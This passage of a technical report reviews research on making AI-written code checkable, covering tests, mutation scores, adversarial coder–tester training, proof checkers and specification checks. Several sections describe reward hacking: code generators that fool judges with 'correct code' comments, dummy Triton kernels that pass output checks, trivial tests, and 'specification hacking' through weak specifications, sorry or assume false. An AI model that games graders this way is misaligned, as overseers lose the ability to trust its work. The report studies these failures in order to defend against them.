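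The study with real people had eight participants, half of them with little programming experience, who worked on eight tasks that the initial code had failed. Their final pass rate fell between the rates simulated users had reached with the two models tested. Because every program started out wrong, the study doesn't show how often the questions would lead people to break correct code. It also measures the program after repair rather than the user's judgment of it.

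On a set of hard tasks with GPT-5.4, the full system reached 91.9%, compared with 72.3% without the links between the request and the description. Translating code into English was therefore only part of the benefit, and much of the rest came from directing users to the lines that might conflict with their request. The drawback is the time users need to answer the system's questions. With GPT-5.4, it asked about 9 questions per ordinary task and 86 per task on a benchmark of complex financial programs. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code.

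### What the reward should pay for

A style reward should help graders judge more accurately when they miss faults because they can't follow the code. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues found bugs by reading when programs were clearly structured, and resorted to weak tests when programs were not. Clearer code helps less when the grader can follow every line but doesn't think of the case that fails. Even if only code that passes the tests can earn the style reward, a tidy program with a bug that the tests miss earns as much as a tidy correct one.

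The reward for an explanation has to fall when the explanation is false. If it depends only on the grader's approval, training would tend to produce the "correct code" comment, which already works on the judges that Moon and colleagues tested, or something subtler. Developers could instead check each claim against what the program does, or reward the explanation only when it moves the grader's verdict towards the ground truth. The second option needs plenty of wrong programs in training, because an empty assurance also moves the verdict towards the truth when the program is correct.

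Developers can also test an explanation style before rewarding it by having the generator defend matched pairs of programs, one correct and one with a small bug. Useful explanations should widen the gap between how often the grader accepts the correct programs and how often it accepts the buggy ones. If both rates rise by about the same amount, the explanations are only making the grader more lenient.

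## What can tests supplied with the code establish?

When the generator supplies tests with its program, the grader can run them as well as read the code. Running a test takes no skill, and deciding whether its expected output is right takes much less skill than judging the program. A grader who can't follow the interval-merging function can still see that [1,2] and [2,3] should become [1,3].

A passing test establishes only that the program gives one output for one input, so the choice of input matters a great deal:

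```python
def test_overlapping():
    assert merge([[1, 3], [2, 6]]) == [[1, 6]]

def test_touching():
    assert merge([[1, 2], [2, 3]]) == [[1, 3]]
```

The faulty interval function passes the first test and fails the second. If the generator supplies only the first test, its expected output is correct, but it doesn't reveal the bug to the grader.

*Property-based testing* reduces the dependence on well-chosen examples. The author states something that must hold for every output, and a tool searches for inputs that break it. Merged intervals should never share a point, so each one must end before the next begins:

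```python
def test_no_shared_points():
    for _ in range(1000):
        merged = merge(random_intervals())
        for left, right in zip(merged, merged[1:]):
            assert left[1] < right[0]
```

Suppose `random_intervals` returns two intervals with whole-number starts from 0 to 9 and lengths from 1 to 3. About 16% of such pairs touch, so 20 random pairs have a 97% chance of exposing the fault. If the starts came from a million possible values, 1,000 pairs would have only about a 0.2% chance. The grader therefore has to look at how the test generates its inputs.

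The property also needs checking. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so the author needs a second property, that the result covers the same points as the input. Writing `<=` in the assertion would build the bug into the test. General conditions like these are harder to judge than single examples, and the programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues recognised only about half of the wrong ones. Random search can't rule out failures on inputs it never tried. Ruling those out would take a proof against a formal specification.

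### Would the tests fail if the program were wrong?

Developers often measure a test suite by its *coverage*, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests execute. High coverage is weak evidence that the code is correct, because a single test on [1,3], [2,6] and [8,10] executes every line of the faulty function and passes.

*Mutation testing* is more demanding. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`, and runs the tests on every copy, or *mutant*. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. If the suite for the faulty function covers only overlapping intervals, nested intervals and empty lists, the mutant with `<=` passes every test, even though it is the correct program. The tool can't detect that it is correct, but the surviving mutant directs the grader to the comparison. The grader can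 then decide whether touching intervals should merge, without having to read code.

A high mutation score doesn't show that the expected outputs are right. Suppose a function should merge [1,2] and [2,3] but keeps them separate. A test that expects them to stay separate passes on this function and fails on a mutant that fixes the bug, which raises the score. Coverage has a similar limit. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites* (2026), coverage correlated strongly with bug detection for tests that models wrote from correct code, but not for tests they wrote from buggy code.

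### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

Rewarding a generator for passing its own tests also rewards it for writing easy ones. Even without that reward, the code and tests can both be wrong because they reflect the same misreading of the request, which *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes as a common-mode failure. For example, a generator asked to merge intervals may wrongly assume that touching intervals should stay separate. It will then write `<` in the function and expect [1,2] and [2,3] to come back unchanged. Every test passes, and the grader can find the fault only by questioning whether an expected output is correct. Having a second model write the tests helps only if it doesn't pick up the misreading from the first model's code, explanation or tests. If the second model is a copy of the first, it may misread the request in the same way even without seeing them.

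In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) compared tests written before the code with tests written after it. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten solutions to each task in three Python benchmarks. They kept programs that ran but failed at least one and no more than half of the reference tests, then chose the one with the subtlest fault for each task. Tests written after the faulty code exposed about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written first. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. Writing the tests first is an easy improvement, but those tests still missed three quarters of the faults, which were chosen to be hard to detect.

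Working out the expected outputs seems to be a large part of what makes tests hard to write. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs known to trigger the faults and written descriptions of the intended behaviour, but the resulting suites still detected at most about 30% of faults. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version. Other tests passed on the buggy code and failed on the fixed version, and reasoning models wrote more of these than other models did.

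### Training one model to write programs and tests

Developers can also reward tests for separating correct programs from wrong ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, did so with a method called CURE, in which a single model learns both jobs. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The researchers run every program on all the generated tests and on a set of trusted tests. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes them all. A generated test $u$ earns

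$$R(u) = \begin{cases} W_{\text{fail}}(u) & \text{if every correct program passes } u,\\ -W_{\text{pass}}(u) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $W_{\text{fail}}(u)$ and $W_{\text{pass}}(u)$ are the numbers of wrong programs that fail and pass the test.

The table shows this rule applied to the eight interval programs from the first section. Six are correct, and two leave touching intervals separate.

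| Generated test | Correct programs passing | Wrong programs passing | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3], [2,6] should give [1,6] | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| [1,2], [2,3] should give [1,3] | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| [1,2], [2,3] should stay unchanged | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| [1,3], [2,6] should stay unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simpler rule, which gives a reward of 1 to any test that all correct programs pass, would reward the first test as much as the second. When the researchers tried that rule, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests and 14.7% of the incorrect ones. With the CURE reward, those figures were 36.5% and 9.1%.

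Wang and colleagues trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on 4,500 contest problems. Across five benchmarks, the accuracy of the generated tests rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points and that of the programs by 5.3. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points when the model wrote 16 programs and kept the one that passed the most of the model's own tests. Tests written by a smaller CURE model also helped to choose among programs written by GPT-4.1-mini. But the smaller model was better at programming than GPT-4.1-mini on all five benchmarks, so this is not an example of a weak grader supervising a stronger generator.

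CURE doesn't need a reference program, but it depends on the trusted tests. If those contain no touching intervals, all eight interval programs count as correct. A ninth program that merges touching intervals but mishandles nested ones would be labelled wrong. The second test in the table would then fail two programs labelled correct and pass the ninth, so it would earn −1 even though it is correct.

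### Separating the coder from the tester

A model that reads its own program before testing it could write trivial tests and collect the reward for passing them. To prevent this, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained two models with opposing rewards. The coder earns more when its programs pass more tests. The tester reads each program and earns more when its tests are valid and the program fails them. For a task with no recorded failures, its reward is

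$$\tfrac12\,(\text{share of valid tests}) + \tfrac12\,(1 - \text{share of tests the program passes}).$$

Once the code has failed some tests, the second term compares new tests with the failed ones. The researchers keep the failed tests and rerun them so that the coder doesn't reintroduce bugs.

In one example, the task was to find three numbers that sum to zero. The coder's early program passed the human-written tests but could return the same triple twice. As training went on, the tester began to write inputs with many repeated numbers, such as [−2,1,1,1,1], which exposed the bug.

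On average over three benchmarks, the coder scored slightly higher than a model trained on human-written tests, with 56.95% against 56.23% at 1.5 billion parameters and 70.72% against 70.37% at 7 billion. Hiding the program from the tester lowered the smaller coder's average to 55.00%. The tester also improved, though it started with low scores. At 7 billion parameters, the accuracy of its tests rose from 27.7% to 36.8%, and its mutation score with a single test rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

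A tester with such low accuracy can still train a good coder because the researchers run each test input through a reference solution and replace any wrong expected output. A grader who receives tests with a new program has no reference solution, so they would have to correct any wrong expected outputs unaided. Neither CURE nor Code-A1 tested whether a person or weaker model judges programs more accurately with the generated tests.

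### When agreement counts against the correct program

The CURE paper also derives a condition for when choosing the program that passes the most generated tests will work. Let $p$ be the probability that a generated test is right, $e_1$ the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and $e_0$ the probability that it passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one, so its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

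$$\mu = p(1-e_1) - (1-p)\,e_0.$$

If $p$ and $e_1$ are both 0.4, the lead is 0.18 when wrong programs pass 10% of wrong tests. When they pass 50%, the lead is −0.06, and running more tests makes the wrong program more likely to win.

*BACE* (2026) argues that a wrong program and a wrong test seldom agree because there are many ways to be wrong. If so, $e_0$ should be small. This is plausible for unrelated mistakes, but misreading the request can cause the same error in many programs and tests.

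Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, deliberately created such a misreading. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to read "at most $n$" as "less than $n$", an error much like the one in the interval function. The model then wrote tasks, programs to solve them, and inputs for the programs. The researchers ran each program to get the answer key, then trained the model on those of its answers that matched the key.

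Running the code didn't protect against the misreading, which appeared in all 431 answer keys that the researchers could check from the first round of one run. After three rounds, the model answered correctly at most 3% of the time on new questions where the two readings differ. When the key came from a program written by the original model, without the planted error, the figure rose to between 23% and 58%. This is a favourable case, because the researchers knew that the original model didn't share the mistake. The questions asked what a program would output, so the experiment didn't train the model to write better code.

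The corrected models increasingly made a new mistake, counting the nearest value above the limit when the limit was missing from the list. The planted model had almost never written tasks of this kind, and when the researchers asked for some, it produced none in 2,061 checkable attempts. It often changed the specification instead, for instance by adding that "the cap itself does not count". An independent programmer who follows the altered specification will agree with the misreading, so the grader has to compare the tests with the user's original request.

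Joint training can also make this kind of agreement more common. *False Frontiers* (2026) trained search agents in two roles, one writing questions with answers and the other trying to answer them. From the second round on, the two roles increasingly agreed on wrong answers.

### Tests as a filter on training data

Tests also affect what a generator learns when developers use them to choose its training examples. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 70,000 model-written programs selected in different ways, plus a fixed set of public examples. They measured pass@1, the share of benchmark problems that the model solves on the first attempt.

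Harder tests produced better models. Pass@1 was 3 points higher when the test writer received a candidate program and had to target edge cases than when it received only the problem. Pass@1 rose another point when the test writer received several programs and had to write tests that at least one of them failed.

Simply adding tests worked less well. Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one raised pass@1 by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again, because stricter filtering removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. Accepting programs that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring them to pass every test, but this depended on the quality of the tests. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% raised the score by a point with the edge-case tests and lowered it by half a point with the basic ones.

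A review by programming experts helps explain why strictness backfired. For 300 Python samples, the experts judged only 21% of the basic tests both correct and complete, and another 53.6% correct but incomplete. Of the programs that failed these tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Agreement between the model-written and expert tests was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Between junior and senior experts, it was 0.77. A test suite can therefore miss some faults and still reject correct programs. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports each testing method's false alarms as well as the bugs it catches.

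A grader should still reject a program that fails a third of its tests. Such a program may be a useful training example, but it may fail when a user runs it. Correctness also matters in training. When Gureja and colleagues held the problems fixed, training on programs that passed their tests produced a model that scored 3 points higher than training on programs that failed.

Model judges did about as well as the edge-case tests at choosing training data. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked one program per problem without running any code, and only about a third of their choices matched those of the tests. Gureja and colleagues inferred how useful the judges were from how well the models trained on their choices performed. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so the generator could not learn which incorrect programs the judges would accept.

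### Rewards that pass wrong programs

Reinforcement learning provides that opportunity, since a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect in an experiment with preregistered main comparisons. Two groups of five runs each trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 250 beginner-level Python tasks for 400 steps. The first group's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the second group's came from a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang then evaluated both groups on 292 new tasks, using the larger test sets.

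The weak tests did little measurable harm to correctness. The group trained on the larger suites finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, and the upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point threshold for concern that Zhang had set in advance. Yet the group with weak tests received 8.37 points more reward during training.

The weak tests accepted 2,821 programs that the larger suites rejected. Zhang classified all of them and judged 47.57% to be truly wrong. The rest included correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected, and programs that failed because of invalid inputs or time limits.

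Developers could have predicted which tasks would produce the errors. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the weak tests failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the errors rewarded in training. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the others. This check needs a stronger suite, but developers can use it to decide which tasks need better tests.

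The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow over 400 training steps, or over 800 steps in a follow-up with two other small models. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have kept them rather than taught new ones. Larger models or longer training could behave differently. Zhang didn't ask people to judge the programs, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding by Wen and colleagues that a two-test reward made wrong programs harder for people to detect.

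In an exploratory follow-up, Zhang tested whether model judges could spot the wrong programs that weak tests accept. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared a wrong program from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a correct one, it scored the correct one higher about 89% of the time. On programs it had written itself, it did so 62% of the time. A second judge did no better on those programs, which suggests that a stronger generator's mistakes are harder for any judge to see. This finding is tentative because it rests on only two judges and one benchmark.

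### Right outputs, wrong method

Some requests specify how a program must work as well as what it returns, and comparing outputs can't check how it works. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, studied models that write kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors, in the Triton language. These kernels are meant to run faster than the ready-made operations they replace from the PyTorch library. A model can pass the tests with a dummy kernel that only copies data, while PyTorch still does the real calculation.

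Woo and colleagues therefore reward a kernel only if it passes several checks. A rule-based tool confirms that the program contains Triton code, calls it, and doesn't rely on PyTorch for the main work. A language model judges whether the kernel does the task. The program then has to compile and match the reference output on five random inputs.

The table shows how often models produced at least one acceptable kernel in ten attempts, with and without the check that the kernel does the work itself. AutoTriton is an earlier model that other researchers trained with a reward based on correct outputs and simpler checks.

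| Model | Single operations, without check | With check | Combined operations, without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

On combined operations, almost all of AutoTriton's apparent success came from kernels that didn't do the task. TritonRL did much better, but most of its apparent success there also came from such kernels, even though its training had included the check. That check used a language model with 235 billion parameters to grade a generator with 8 billion, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker grader could have caught the shortcuts.

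## When can a machine-checked proof replace the grader's judgement?

Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every input that the specification allows. In verified code generation, the generator delivers a program, a specification and a proof, and a separate program checks the proof. The grader still has to decide whether the specification matches the request, so a proof replaces only part of their judgement.

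A specification usually consists of *preconditions*, which the inputs must satisfy, and *postconditions*, which the output must satisfy. Loops are often the hardest part to prove because they can run any number of times. The standard technique is to find a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. For a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$, a suitable invariant is that the total after $i$ passes is $i(i+1)/2$. When the loop stops, $i$ equals $n$, so the total is $n(n+1)/2$, which is the postcondition.

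Most of the research uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications. The author writes the conditions and invariants, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. Verus does much the same for Rust, a language for fast, low-level software, so its proofs must also rule out problems such as numbers too large for the machine's integers. Lean is a proof assistant. The author constructs the proof explicitly, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step.

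### Hard to find, easy to check

Finding a proof can take a lot of work. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic's Fable 5 model searches for Lean proofs by delegating parts of the work to copies of itself. The hardest proofs took more than 300 copies. Checking a proof requires only the finished file, and anyone with the same version of Lean can repeat the check.

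A machine-checked proof is the strongest form of checkability in the report so far because persuasion has no effect on the checker. A generator that learns to write more plausible explanations may fool a person or a small model, but a plausible proof with one invalid step still fails. Unless the checker has a bug, it is sound however hard developers optimise the generator against it. Completeness is less certain, since the checker rejects a correct program if the generator can't find a proof, but that puts the burden on the generator, which is the stronger party.

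The checker must also prevent the generator from skipping the proof or changing what it has to prove. Lean accepts the word `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, and Dafny accepts `assume false`, a contradiction from which anything follows. A generator could also add a convenient axiom or weaken the statement. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore check automatically that the statement matches the original byte for byte and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

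### The interval task as a specification

For the interval task, a full specification in Dafny could look like this:

```dafny
predicate Covers(s: seq<(real, real)>, p: real) {
  exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && s[i].0 <= p <= s[i].1
}

method Merge(input: seq<(real, real)>)
    returns (out: seq<(real, real)>)
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |input| ==> input[i].0 <= input[i].1
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |out| ==> out[i].0 <= out[i].1
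  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |out| ==> out[i].1 < out[j].0
  ensures forall p: real :: Covers(out, p) <==> Covers(input, p)
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that no input interval ends before it starts. The first `ensures` line applies the same condition to the output. The second requires every output interval to end before any later one begins, so the output is sorted and its intervals are strictly separated. The last requires the output to cover exactly the same points as the input.

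Neither faulty function from the first section can meet this specification. Given [1,2] and [2,3], both return the intervals unchanged, but the specification requires each interval to end before the next one starts. Once repaired, even the tangled version can pass with a proof, and the grader doesn't have to read the code.

The specification can have the same weaknesses as the property-based test in the previous section. Without the last line, Dafny would give a valid proof for a useless program that always returns an empty list. With `<=` instead of `<` in the separation clause, Dafny would verify both faulty functions. A subtler mistake is to make the endpoints and the points whole numbers. The intervals [1,2] and [3,4] then cover the same points as [1,4], so a program could wrongly merge them.

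Each of these mistakes takes only a word, a symbol or a missing line, and a grader can find it only by thinking about what the user wanted. Specifications also aren't always simpler than programs. In one problem that Serbanuta and colleagues use, the task is to reverse the digits of an integer. The program does this with a loop and the specification does it with a recursive function, so a grader who struggles with the program may struggle with the specification too.

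### How much models can prove

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications and asked nine models to write programs and proofs for them. "Vericoding" is their term for generating verified code from a formal specification. Models generally had five attempts at each task and saw the error messages after each failure. The table covers the tasks that passed quality checks and excludes a separate group of 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

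| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

The figures usually quoted from this benchmark come from the last column, and no single model reached them. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the low Lean scores mainly to the models' training on mathematical theorems rather than programs. Verus is newer than Dafny, so models have fewer examples to learn from, and its proofs have to deal with machine-level details.

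Scores have risen quickly since then. *VERINA* (2025) tests code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 Lean tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 originally wrote correct code for 72.6% of them, correct specifications for 52.3% and successful proofs for 4.9%. In *P³* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro was given the specifications and wrote accepted programs with proofs for 60.8% of the tasks when it wrote the program first. Planning the program and the proof together raised this to 72.0%. Some correct programs are much easier to prove than others, so a generator does better if it considers the proof when choosing the program.

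By October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues' system had proved or refuted the statement in all 189 VERINA tasks. A grader learns far more from a refutation, which proves the statement false, than from a failed search for a proof. The statements were fixed in advance, so the result isn't directly comparable with the scores for writing programs.

The same month, Serbanuta and colleagues reported proving all 1,325 theorems they derived from VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 contest problems in Rust. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. The researchers' company makes the tool they used, but who runs the kernel doesn't affect whether it accepts a proof. The result also doesn't seem to be due only to the tool, since Opus 5.5 working alone under the benchmark's original Verus rules failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

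That experiment supplied both the specification and the program. The scores that Serbanuta and colleagues quote from VeriContest's own evaluation show how much this matters. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, wrote correct code for 92% of the problems but correct specifications for only 48%. It proved 14% on the first attempt and completed the whole job from the description for 5%. Newer models have almost eliminated the proof bottleneck on problems of this size, but Serbanuta and colleagues didn't measure whether they also write better specifications from descriptions.

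Harder proofs are still a challenge. Ganguly and colleagues generated new tasks from Rust programs and proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. They had deliberately included some false statements, so not every unproved statement is a failure.

### Proofs of the wrong specification

Benchmark specifications can be wrong too. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the model proved something other than what the task's creators intended.

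*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) was designed as a strict test of specification writing. It contains 161 Lean problems with hidden reference specifications. For each problem, a model has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no approach completed more than one problem.

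*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best agent completed 59 problems. The agents also flagged many of the references as wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed these findings and accepted that 80 of the 161 specifications were faulty. The most common faults were small logical errors. In 15 problems, for example, the specification required a condition *and* a result, when it should have required the result only *if* the condition held.

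Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. For many of the rest, the proof succeeded. The Claude agents certified 34 programs against flawed specifications, and the GPT agents certified 33. Proofs succeeded more often when the flaw made the specification weaker. A successful proof is therefore little evidence that the specification is right, and may be a sign that it is too weak.

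In another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the agents' specifications followed a different reasonable reading of the description. The two readings usually differed on inputs at the edge of what the description covered, like touching intervals. When Sosso and colleagues let the agents prove programs against their own specifications, and counted those that the agents judged valid, the Claude agents succeeded on 96.2% of the feasible problems. This figure is optimistic because, although CLEVER's creators confirmed the faults in the references, the agents judged the new specifications themselves, with a manual inspection by Sosso and colleagues.

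### Training a generator with a verifier

Proof checkers can also supply the reward in training. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 618 Dafny tasks derived from APPS, the collection that Wen and colleagues used. Each prompt contained a description and a formal specification, and the model had to fill in the program. It wrote eight candidates per task, and each earned

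$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it compiled and Dafny verified it,}\\ 0.1 & \text{if it compiled but did not verify,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A candidate also earned nothing if it changed the specification or used a trick such as `assume false`. The training algorithm was a variant of GRPO, which compares each candidate's reward with those of other candidates for the same task. The 0.1 reward for compiling therefore provided some training signal even when no candidate verified, as long as some compiled and others didn't.

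On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The reward formula implies that between 53% and 58% of the programs were verified at that peak. The exact share is unclear because programs that merely compiled also counted towards the average.

Tan then looked at the model's programs for five of the held-out tasks. In one task, about packing cowbells into boxes, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero, so Dafny correctly verified the model's program, `result := 0`. In another, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model just called it. That program may well be right, but rewarding it teaches the model little about programming. Tan calls this *specification hacking*. Five tasks are too few to estimate how common it was.

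The proof checker worked correctly in these cases, but the generator still earned rewards for useless code, even though it didn't write the specifications. If it had written them, and the reward had depended only on verification, the easiest strategy would have been to write an empty specification every time. A separate author must write the specification, or a separate check must approve it, before the generator can be rewarded for a proof.

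To fix this, Tan filtered the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each Dafny task in the vericoding benchmark on its difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, which were much harder to train on. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training.

Better specifications had also removed the easy rewards that drove the earlier progress. To see why this slows learning, suppose the reward were simply 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else. The model learns from a task only if some of its $K$ candidates verify and some don't. If each verifies with probability $p$, the chance of this is

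$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

If each candidate independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 94% when $p$ is 30% but only 8% when $p$ is 1%. The model therefore learns nothing from most attempts at very hard tasks.

In a third experiment, Tan gave a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, up to four attempts per task. After each failure, the model received its last program and Dafny's error messages. The reward for success on attempt $t$ was $0.75^{t-1}$, which fell from 1 on the first attempt to 0.42 on the fourth. The penalty for changing the specification or bypassing verification was now 0.5. Training raised the share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts from 5.4% to 31.1%.

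The thesis's summary misleadingly presents this as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%. The 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward after one attempt, and the model could have earned it without producing any verified programs, if nearly every program compiled. The fair comparison is with the larger model before training. The model also learned little about repairing proofs. In the logged held-out runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt. After a failure, the model often replaced its program with an empty or nearly empty one.

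### Comparing the specification with the description and the code

Without a trustworthy specification, developers can at least check that the generator's own specification agrees with the rest of its output. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) checks a program, its specification and an English description against one another. It uses Dafny to check that the program meets the specification. The other five checks use GPT-4 to reconstruct one item from another, such as a new program from the specification alone, and then compare the result with the original. *Clover* compares programs by running both on five inputs, specifications by using Dafny to try to prove them equivalent, and descriptions by using GPT-4.

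Suppose the coverage clause is missing from the interval specification. A specification that GPT-4 writes from the description would probably include the clause, and Dafny then could not prove the two specifications equivalent. GPT-4 might also follow the incomplete specification and write a program that returns an empty list. That program's output would differ from the original program's on the first real input.

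Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook-level Dafny programs and 240 altered versions, four for each program. Each altered version changed the specification, the description, both of these, or the specification and the program. All the altered versions still passed Dafny's own verification. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when it ran each check once, and 52 when a check could succeed in any of ten runs. It accepted none of the altered versions either way.

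The table shows the individual checks with ten runs each, for correct programs and for the two kinds of alteration that weaken the specification but leave the program unchanged.

| Check | Correct programs that passed | Weakened specifications rejected | Rejected when the description was weakened too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program meets specification | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Program rebuilt from specification | 95% | 27% | 35% |
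| Specification rebuilt from description | 88% | 100% | 50% |
| Description rebuilt from specification | 100% | 22% | 7% |
| Description rebuilt from program | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Program rebuilt from description | 93% | 7% | 30% |

Only one of Clover's checks caught every weakened specification, and it depended on an accurate description. When the description was also weak, no single check caught more than 72% of them, and Clover needed to combine all its checks.

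Zero wrong acceptances in 240 cases is encouraging but doesn't establish a negligible error rate. If the cases were independent, a checker that wrongly accepted 1% of such cases would still have about a 9% chance of accepting none. The evidence is weaker than that because the cases were variations on 60 programs. Sun and colleagues also wrote the altered versions themselves, so no generator had learned to get past the checks. On a separate set of 50 programs, Clover could handle only 33, mostly because the rest used helper functions. It accepted 24 of those, all correct, and rejected nine, of which six were wrong and three were correct.

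Clover can't detect a mistake that appears in the description, program and specification alike, just as tests can't catch a misreading that their author has written into them. If all three wrongly keep touching intervals separate, for example, Clover finds no inconsistency. Sun and colleagues left such cases out of their test because a consistent set is a correct answer to a different problem. To catch these mistakes, the comparison has to begin with the user's own words, which must be precise enough to determine one output for every input.

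Examples of right and wrong answers offer a different kind of check on a specification because they can come from outside the generator. VeriContest includes one set of cases that a correct specification must accept and another that it must reject. An empty specification accepts everything, so it fails on the second set. When Serbanuta and colleagues translated the benchmark's specifications for their tool, they could confirm 658 of 1,007 with these cases. Many of the others contained conditions that the test couldn't evaluate or took too long to run. For all the unconfirmed specifications, the researchers relied mainly on an AI agent's review of some or all of each group.

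### What a proof leaves out

Even a specification that describes the output perfectly can omit other things users care about. The interval specification, for example, sets no limit on running time. The tangled interval function removes items from the front of a Python list, which makes Python shift all the remaining items each time. Once repaired, the function would meet the specification but still be very slow on a long list. Specifications can cover memory use, security or running time, but only if someone thinks to include them.

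A proof also depends on assumptions about everything the program uses. The interval functions call Python's `sorted`, so a proof must either assume that it sorts correctly or include a proof of the sorting code. A proof about the source code doesn't rule out faults in the compiler, the operating system or the processor.

Often the proof is about a translation of the code rather than the code that runs. Serbanuta et al. and Ganguly et al. both translate Rust into Lean, prove theorems about the translation, and test whether the two versions behave alike. Serbanuta et al. found no differences in 19,555 test cases, but those cases came from only 105 of the 1,007 programs. The link between the proof and the program therefore depends on tests, which can miss differences. Ganguly et al. also had to exclude programs that used common features such as hash tables, because their tools couldn't handle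 them.

Large existing codebases are even harder to verify because most have no formal specification, so someone would have to work out what each part is supposed to do before proving anything about it. Tan notes that published verification projects often contain three to ten times as much proof as code. Verification takes so much expert labour that people have so far used it mostly on critical components such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography.

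Models may reduce that labour, but they do worse on whole projects than on single functions. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on 43 multi-module Lean projects adapted from real repositories. The best agent completed 27. The strongest agents met more than 80% of the individual specifications, but they failed to find invariants shared between modules, build up reusable lemmas, and keep the whole project consistent.

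## Does splitting code into smaller units make it easier to check?

Models prove single functions correct far more reliably than whole projects. People and small models have a similar problem when reading code, because they can keep track of only so much of a program at once. A generator could therefore divide its work into pieces that a grader can judge one at a time. This helps if the grader would otherwise lose track of the code, but it can also introduce faults in how the pieces fit together.

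### Scoring a split by how fast people repair it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, had GPT-4 rewrite its solutions to contest problems as sets of smaller functions, then gave the faulty ones to programmers to repair. (The same two researchers led the study of the two-test reward.) They scored each way of splitting a program by its *assistive value*,

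$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \text{eval}(A_d^t)\,dt,$$

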